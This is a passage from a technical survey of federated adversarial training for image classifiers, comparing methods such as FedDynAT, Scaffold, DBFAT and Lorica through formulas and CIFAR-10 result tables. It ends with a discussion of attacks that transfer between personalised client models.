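An epoch also takes more gradient steps on clients with more data. In batches of 32, one pass over 10,000 images takes 313 steps, while one pass over 500 images takes 16. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave each client 500 images and found that their method, DBFAT, converged very slowly with two local epochs and slowly with 20, so they chose five. At that batch size, 20 epochs would take about 320 steps, roughly as many as one epoch for a client with 10,000 images, so the number of steps alone can't explain why 20 was too many. The researchers suggest that the model may overfit when it trains on the same few images so often.

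### A falling schedule and a curvature penalty

Shah and colleagues proposed two ways to use many local epochs without losing as much robustness. The first, FedCurvAT, adds a penalty for moving away from the other clients' models. Client k minimises its adversarial loss plus

$$\lambda \sum_{j\neq k}\sum_i F_{j,i}\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_{j,i}\big)^2$$

where $\theta_{j,i}$ is parameter i of client j's local model at the end of the previous round. The weight $F_{j,i}$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly client j's predictions depend on that parameter. A client can therefore change parameters that the others hardly use, but pays for changing those they rely on.

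The penalty helped most when clients trained for many local epochs. After 50 rounds with five clients, it raised accuracy under PGD from 27.8% to 31.0% with 20 local epochs, and from 24.5% to 32.0% with 50. On a larger network, VGG-9, it changed accuracy by only −0.7 to +1.4 points with five or ten clients.

The second proposal, FedDynAT, combines this penalty with a falling number of local epochs:

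$$E_t = E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F_E\rfloor}$$

rounded to a whole number. In one of their runs, $E_0 = 50$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $F_E = 5$, so clients train for 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on. If they never go below one epoch, this comes to about 500 epochs over 50 rounds, compared with 2,500 at a constant 50. The schedule allows fast progress early and limits drift later, when it does the most harm.

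The table gives natural accuracy and accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 5 clients, 50 rounds | 5 clients, 100 rounds | 10 clients, 50 rounds | 10 clients, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 67.1 / 27.8 | 64.9 / 35.0 | 61.6 / 25.4 | 61.6 / 25.4 |
| FedCurvAT | 66.6 / 31.0 | 65.8 / 35.2 | 61.9 / 30.7 | 61.9 / 30.7 |
| FedPGD with falling schedule | 66.5 / 34.8 | 66.8 / 35.0 | 61.8 / 30.0 | 61.9 / 31.4 |
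| FedDynAT | 66.6 / 35.3 | 66.8 / 35.9 | 62.3 / 32.5 | 62.6 / 33.3 |

With five clients, FedDynAT leads FedPGD in robust accuracy by 7.5 points after 50 rounds but by only 0.9 after 100. Part of the early lead may come from how the team tuned FedPGD. They tried 1, 5 and 20 local epochs and reported the run with the best natural accuracy, although a run with fewer epochs might have been more robust. With ten clients, the lead is 7.1 points after 50 rounds and 7.9 after 100. With two clients, FedDynAT has no lead.

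With five clients, the falling schedule alone provides most of the gain, and it requires less communication than adding the penalty. A FedCurvAT client uploads its Fisher values along with its parameters, which doubles the upload. Expanding the square in the penalty lets the server send the other clients' information as two sums, $\sum_j F_j$ and $\sum_j F_j\theta_j$, so each client downloads three model-sized vectors instead of one. FedDynAT needed 100 rounds to match what FedPGD with one local epoch reached in 800. That is one eighth of the rounds but about a third of the communication, with 500 model-sized transfers per client instead of 1,600.

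### How FedProx and Scaffold limit drift

FedProx uses a simpler penalty than FedCurvAT. It pulls every parameter towards the global model with equal strength. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, which builds its analysis on FedProx, gives client k's objective as

$$F_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} L(\theta, x_{kj}, y_{kj}) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^t\|^2$$

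where $\theta^t$ is the global model at the start of the round. For federated adversarial training, the client computes the loss L on attacked images. The second term is the proximal term, and its gradient, $\mu(\theta-\theta^t)$, grows with the distance the client has moved.

A weak proximal term can have a large effect over ten local epochs but a much smaller one over a single epoch. Zhu and colleagues use μ = 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum, each step removes 0.01% of the client's current distance from the global model. A displacement made at the start therefore shrinks by about 3% over the 313 steps of one epoch and by about 27% over ten epochs. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective steps about ten times larger, raising these figures to about 27% and 96%.

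Scaffold, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects the direction of each step instead of penalising distance. Each client stores a control variate $c_k$, an estimate of its usual gradient, and the server keeps their average c. The local update becomes

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,\big(g_k - c_k + c\big)$$

where $g_k$ is the client's current gradient. Subtracting $c_k$ removes the client's own bias, and adding c replaces it with the average direction of all clients. After local training, the client updates $c_k$ and sends the change to the server with its model.

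An example with two clients and a single parameter θ shows how FedAvg, FedProx and Scaffold differ. The clients' losses are $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta+1)^2$, and the global model is at 0, which minimises their average loss. In FedAvg, enough local training takes the clients to +1 and −1. In FedProx with μ = 1, they stop at +0.5 and −0.5. In Scaffold, the first client's gradient at the global model is −1, so its control variate is $c_1 = -1$, and the average over both clients is 0. Its corrected gradient is (θ − 1) + 1 = θ, which is zero at the global model, so the first client stays there, as does the second by the same calculation.

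Adversarial training could weaken Scaffold's correction. Clients compute the control variates on adversarial images from an earlier round, so the control variates may point in the wrong direction if the attack now produces very different perturbations.

### What the optimisers change in the four methods

Chen and colleagues ran all four methods with both optimisers on CIFAR-10, using five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Each cell gives natural, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy.

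| Method | FedAvg | FedProx | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 46.96 / 26.74 / 22.47 | 49.57 / 28.48 / 21.31 | 49.52 / 27.46 / 20.27 |
| FedTRADES | 46.06 / 26.31 / 21.70 | 48.14 / 27.75 / 21.13 | 47.78 / 27.31 / 20.04 |
| FedMART | 25.67 / 18.10 / 14.41 | 28.32 / 19.32 / 15.91 | 27.80 / 20.03 / 16.85 |
| FedGAIRAT | 48.42 / 27.20 / 21.96 | 49.61 / 29.34 / 21.33 | 49.54 / 27.23 / 20.16 |

FedProx and Scaffold both raise natural accuracy by one to three points for every method, and accuracy under PGD-20 by up to 2.1 points. But AutoAttack accuracy falls for FedPGD, FedTRADES and FedGAIRAT, by about 0.6 to 1.2 points with FedProx and 1.7 to 2.2 with Scaffold. For FedPGD, the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy grows from 4.3 points to 7.2 with either optimiser, so the gain under PGD-20 is probably not a real gain in robustness. Only FedMART improves on all three measures, though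 it remains last.

Calibrating the loss helps far more than either optimiser. It adds 17 points to FedPGD's natural accuracy, while FedProx adds 2.6.

Zhu and colleagues obtained better results for FedPGD with Scaffold:

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedProx | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.1 / 32.6 / 29.2 | 60.0 / 33.8 / 30.1 | 61.4 / 34.1 / 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.6 / 15.4 / 12.2 | 31.9 / 15.3 / 12.0 | 40.0 / 19.3 / 15.3 |
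| SVHN | 91.5 / 69.0 / 66.6 | 91.0 / 68.5 / 65.8 | 90.8 / 69.5 / 67.2 |

Here Scaffold raises AutoAttack accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 3.1 points, while FedProx helps only on CIFAR-10. Combining Scaffold with slack aggregation gives 33.3% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.7% for slack aggregation with FedAvg.

The results may conflict because Zhu and colleagues' clients train for two to ten epochs per round, and so have more drift to correct, or because they hold some images of every class. Neither group varied these conditions separately. In other tests, Scaffold lowered the natural accuracy of PGD training by four points (Zhang, Li and colleagues), and the drift-reducing optimisers usually did worse than FedAvg on vision transformers (Aldahdooh and colleagues). Scaffold is worth trying when clients train for several epochs, provided the resulting model is tested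 with AutoAttack.

### DBFAT: using the global model as a target

The global model can also guide a client through its predictions. DBFAT (Decision Boundary based Federated Adversarial Training), the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues, uses this loss for image i:

$$\ell_i = -\rho_i\ln q_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,g\big), \qquad \rho_i = 1-\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Here q is the local model's prediction on the attacked image, g is the global model's prediction on the clean one, and $d_i$ is the number of attack steps, counted in the same way as GAIRAT's κ. The sum is over the batch.

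This weighting is much weaker than GAIRAT's in a batch of normal size. If half of a batch of 32 images fool the model at step 6 and the other half fool it from the start, the steps add up to 96. The first half then get a weight of 1 − 6/96 ≈ 0.94 and the second half get 1. GAIRAT would give them relative weights of 0.12 and 1.

The KL term differs from the one in FedTRADES because its target stays fixed during the round. Suppose the global model gives the invented minority-class image probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and local training has since changed the client's clean prediction to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If the client's attacked prediction is 0.05, 0.8 and 0.15, its divergence is 0.72 from the global model's prediction but only 0.03 from the client's own clean prediction. Using the global target therefore counteracts the bias that the client has just acquired.

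Matching the global model's predictions might also protect classes that a client doesn't hold. If the global model gives a cat image a 10% chance of being a dog, matching that prediction keeps the client from driving the dog score to zero. But the global model's predictions may be a poor target if it is biased or still inaccurate early in training.

On skewed data, DBFAT had the highest natural, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy on these four datasets. In the table, the closest competitor is the method with the next-highest AutoAttack accuracy.

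| Dataset | DBFAT | Closest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2 / 27.0 / 21.2 | AVMixup, 48.2 / 24.3 / 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.3 / 24.5 / 22.5 | AVMixup, 46.6 / 23.6 / 19.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.2 / 16.2 / 14.0 | TRADES, 37.8 / 15.5 / 13.3 |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 61.4 / 26.5 / 22.1 | AVMixup, 59.6 / 25.8 / 21.9 |

The lead under AutoAttack ranges from 0.2 to 3.0 points. Zhang, Li and colleagues then removed each part of the method in turn and measured natural accuracy and average accuracy under four attacks:

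| Version | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| DBFAT | 52.2 / 27.8 | 75.9 / 59.6 |
| Without the weights | 48.4 / 25.9 | 72.4 / 56.3 |
| Without the KL term | 51.0 / 26.8 | 74.0 / 58.2 |

In the ablation, removing the weights does more harm than removing the KL term, which is hard to explain when the formula gives weights that barely differ. Without the KL term, DBFAT is PGD training with those weights, yet it reaches 51.0% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain PGD training reached only 15.3% in the main comparison. Either the plain PGD baseline failed to train or the experiments used stronger weights than the formula gives. The ablation therefore can't show which part matters. In later CIFAR-10 tests by Qiao and colleagues, DBFAT did almost no better than PGD training under AutoAttack.

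### Clients that cannot afford adversarial training

All the methods so far assume that every client can run the attack, which in FedPGD makes training take about 11 times as much computation. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes FedRBN for federations where only some clients can run it. The others train on clean images and obtain robustness from the clients that can, through batch-normalisation statistics.

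A batch-normalisation layer keeps a running mean and variance for each channel. It subtracts the mean from the channel's values and divides by the standard deviation, so that the next layer receives inputs on a consistent scale. Attacked images produce different means and variances from clean ones. A client that trains only on clean images does not measure the statistics of attacked images, but it can get them from clients that train on such images. The statistics are tiny compared with the model, so sharing them adds almost no communication.

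In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, FedRBN reached 47.8% natural accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10, 26.3% under PGD-20 and 21.3% under AutoAttack, close to FedPGD's 47.0%, 26.7% and 22.5%. On SVHN, where their FedPGD model apparently failed to train, FedRBN reached 53.9%, 32.3% and 28.4%. The benchmark simulates a few well-equipped institutions, so it doesn't test the setting FedRBN was designed for. A better comparison would give every method the same total computation and vary the number of clients that can run the attack.

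Batch normalisation can also affect comparisons of other methods, because its statistics differ between clients that hold different classes. Zhu and colleagues average the batch normalisation layers as FedAvg does, while Shah and colleagues leave them out of their VGG network.

### Giving every client some shared data

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (December 2025), clients reduce the skew directly by adding images from a shared IID set to their own. In one test, five clients each held two CIFAR-10 classes and trained for three local epochs in each of 50 rounds. The table shows how accuracy changed with the fraction of the shared set each client received.

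| Share received | Natural | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| 40% | 70.1% | 54.8% |
| 90% | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| 100% | 73.8% | 56.2% |

The first 10% provides most of the benefit. In a harder test, where each of ten clients held one class, sharing raised natural accuracy from 11.0% to 67.4%. Each client in that test received 500 shared images per class, or 5,000 in total, at least as many as its own share of CIFAR-10. A client with one class could hardly learn to separate it from the others without such images. But institutions that can't share their records would need suitable public or donated data.

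The robust accuracies are difficult to compare with those of other papers because the researchers add random noise to the images before testing. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 colour levels, which is three times the attack's bound. It can disrupt a perturbation prepared without allowing for noise. The study also claims higher natural accuracy than CalFAT, at 68.5% against 64.7%, but the CalFAT figure matches its score on the small network, whereas the new method uses a ResNet-18. With a ResNet-18, CalFAT reached 76.7% without any shared data.

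In the same study, with five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4, increasing local epochs from one to three raised natural accuracy from 72.1% to 81.3% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 70% to 65%. With ten clients, accuracy under PGD fell from 78% to 68%. However, 78% is higher than the one-epoch model's natural accuracy of 73.6%, so the attack scores probably come from different or fewer images and deserve little weight.

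### Separate models for separate clients

A single global model is not the only possible goal. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, give each client its own classifier and share only the layers that extract features. They start from large pre-trained networks and fine-tune them with LoRA-FA, a method that leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + AB$$

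A and B are narrow matrices, and training changes only B. If W is a 768 × 768 matrix and the correction has rank 8, the client trains 6,144 numbers in that layer instead of 589,824. It uploads these to the server for aggregation and keeps its classifier, the last layer, local. A second phase trains only selected layers to improve natural accuracy.

Qi and colleagues first tested this kind of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 without federation, using TRADES as the loss. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers.

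| Network | Training | Trained parameters | Memory | Natural | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | All weights | 11.2 million | 1.25 GB | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-18 | LoRA-FA | 0.26 million | 0.49 GB | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | All weights | 84.8 million | 4.86 GB | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| ViT-B | LoRA-FA | 1.04 million | 1.57 GB | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| ViT-L | All weights | 292.1 million | 11.43 GB | 70.7% | 62.2% |
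| ViT-L | LoRA-FA | 1.15 million | 3.32 GB | 75.9% | 63.0% |

LoRA-FA improves both accuracies on the two transformers but makes ResNet-18 eight points less robust. Training time falls much less than memory does, from 1,900 to 1,460 seconds per epoch on ViT-B, because the client still has to run the attack through the whole network.

Qi and colleagues tested three transformers in a federated setting, with clients training for five local epochs in each of 15 rounds. On average, natural and robust accuracy were higher when clients shared only the LoRA-FA layers than when they also shared the classifier. They report that the full method improved natural accuracy by up to 55.0% and robustness by up to 35.3%, and made communication up to 68 times more efficient.

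These gains are not directly comparable with the benchmarks of the four methods, because each client's test images had the same mix of classes as its training images. If 90% of a client's images belong to one class in both sets, a personal classifier can learn a useful bias towards that class, which puts a global model that aims for balanced predictions at a disadvantage. A hospital that will only see its own patients may prefer the personal model, while one that expects its mix of patients to change has more reason to choose the balanced model.

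### Attacks that transfer between clients

Personal models also change what an attacker knows. When every client uses the same global model, a malicious client has an exact copy of the model it wants to fool. With personal models, it can only craft an attack on its own model and hope that the attack works on another. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, from August 2026, analyses this case for FedProx. It measures transfer by how close the attacked image's loss on the victim's model is to its loss on the attacker's model, and gives the upper bound

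$$|L_A - L_V| \;\le\; \iota\eta\sum_c |p_V(c)-p_A(c)| + \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,G_l, \qquad b = 1-\eta\mu+\eta\gamma$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_V$ are the class frequencies of the attacker and the victim, m is the number of local steps, $G_l$ is the largest gradient at a given step, and ι and γ are constants. The printed theorem omits the absolute values. Without them, the first sum would always be zero, because each set of frequencies adds up to one.

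The bound is smaller when the two clients have similar class frequencies, take fewer local steps or use a stronger proximal term. The measures that keep local models close enough to average well may therefore help attacks transfer between them. But a large upper bound doesn't show that clients with different data are safe from each other. A small difference in loss can mean either that the attack fools both models or that both resist it. Personal models still need adversarial training and a test in which the attacker knows the victim's parameters, since an attacker may obtain them by other means.
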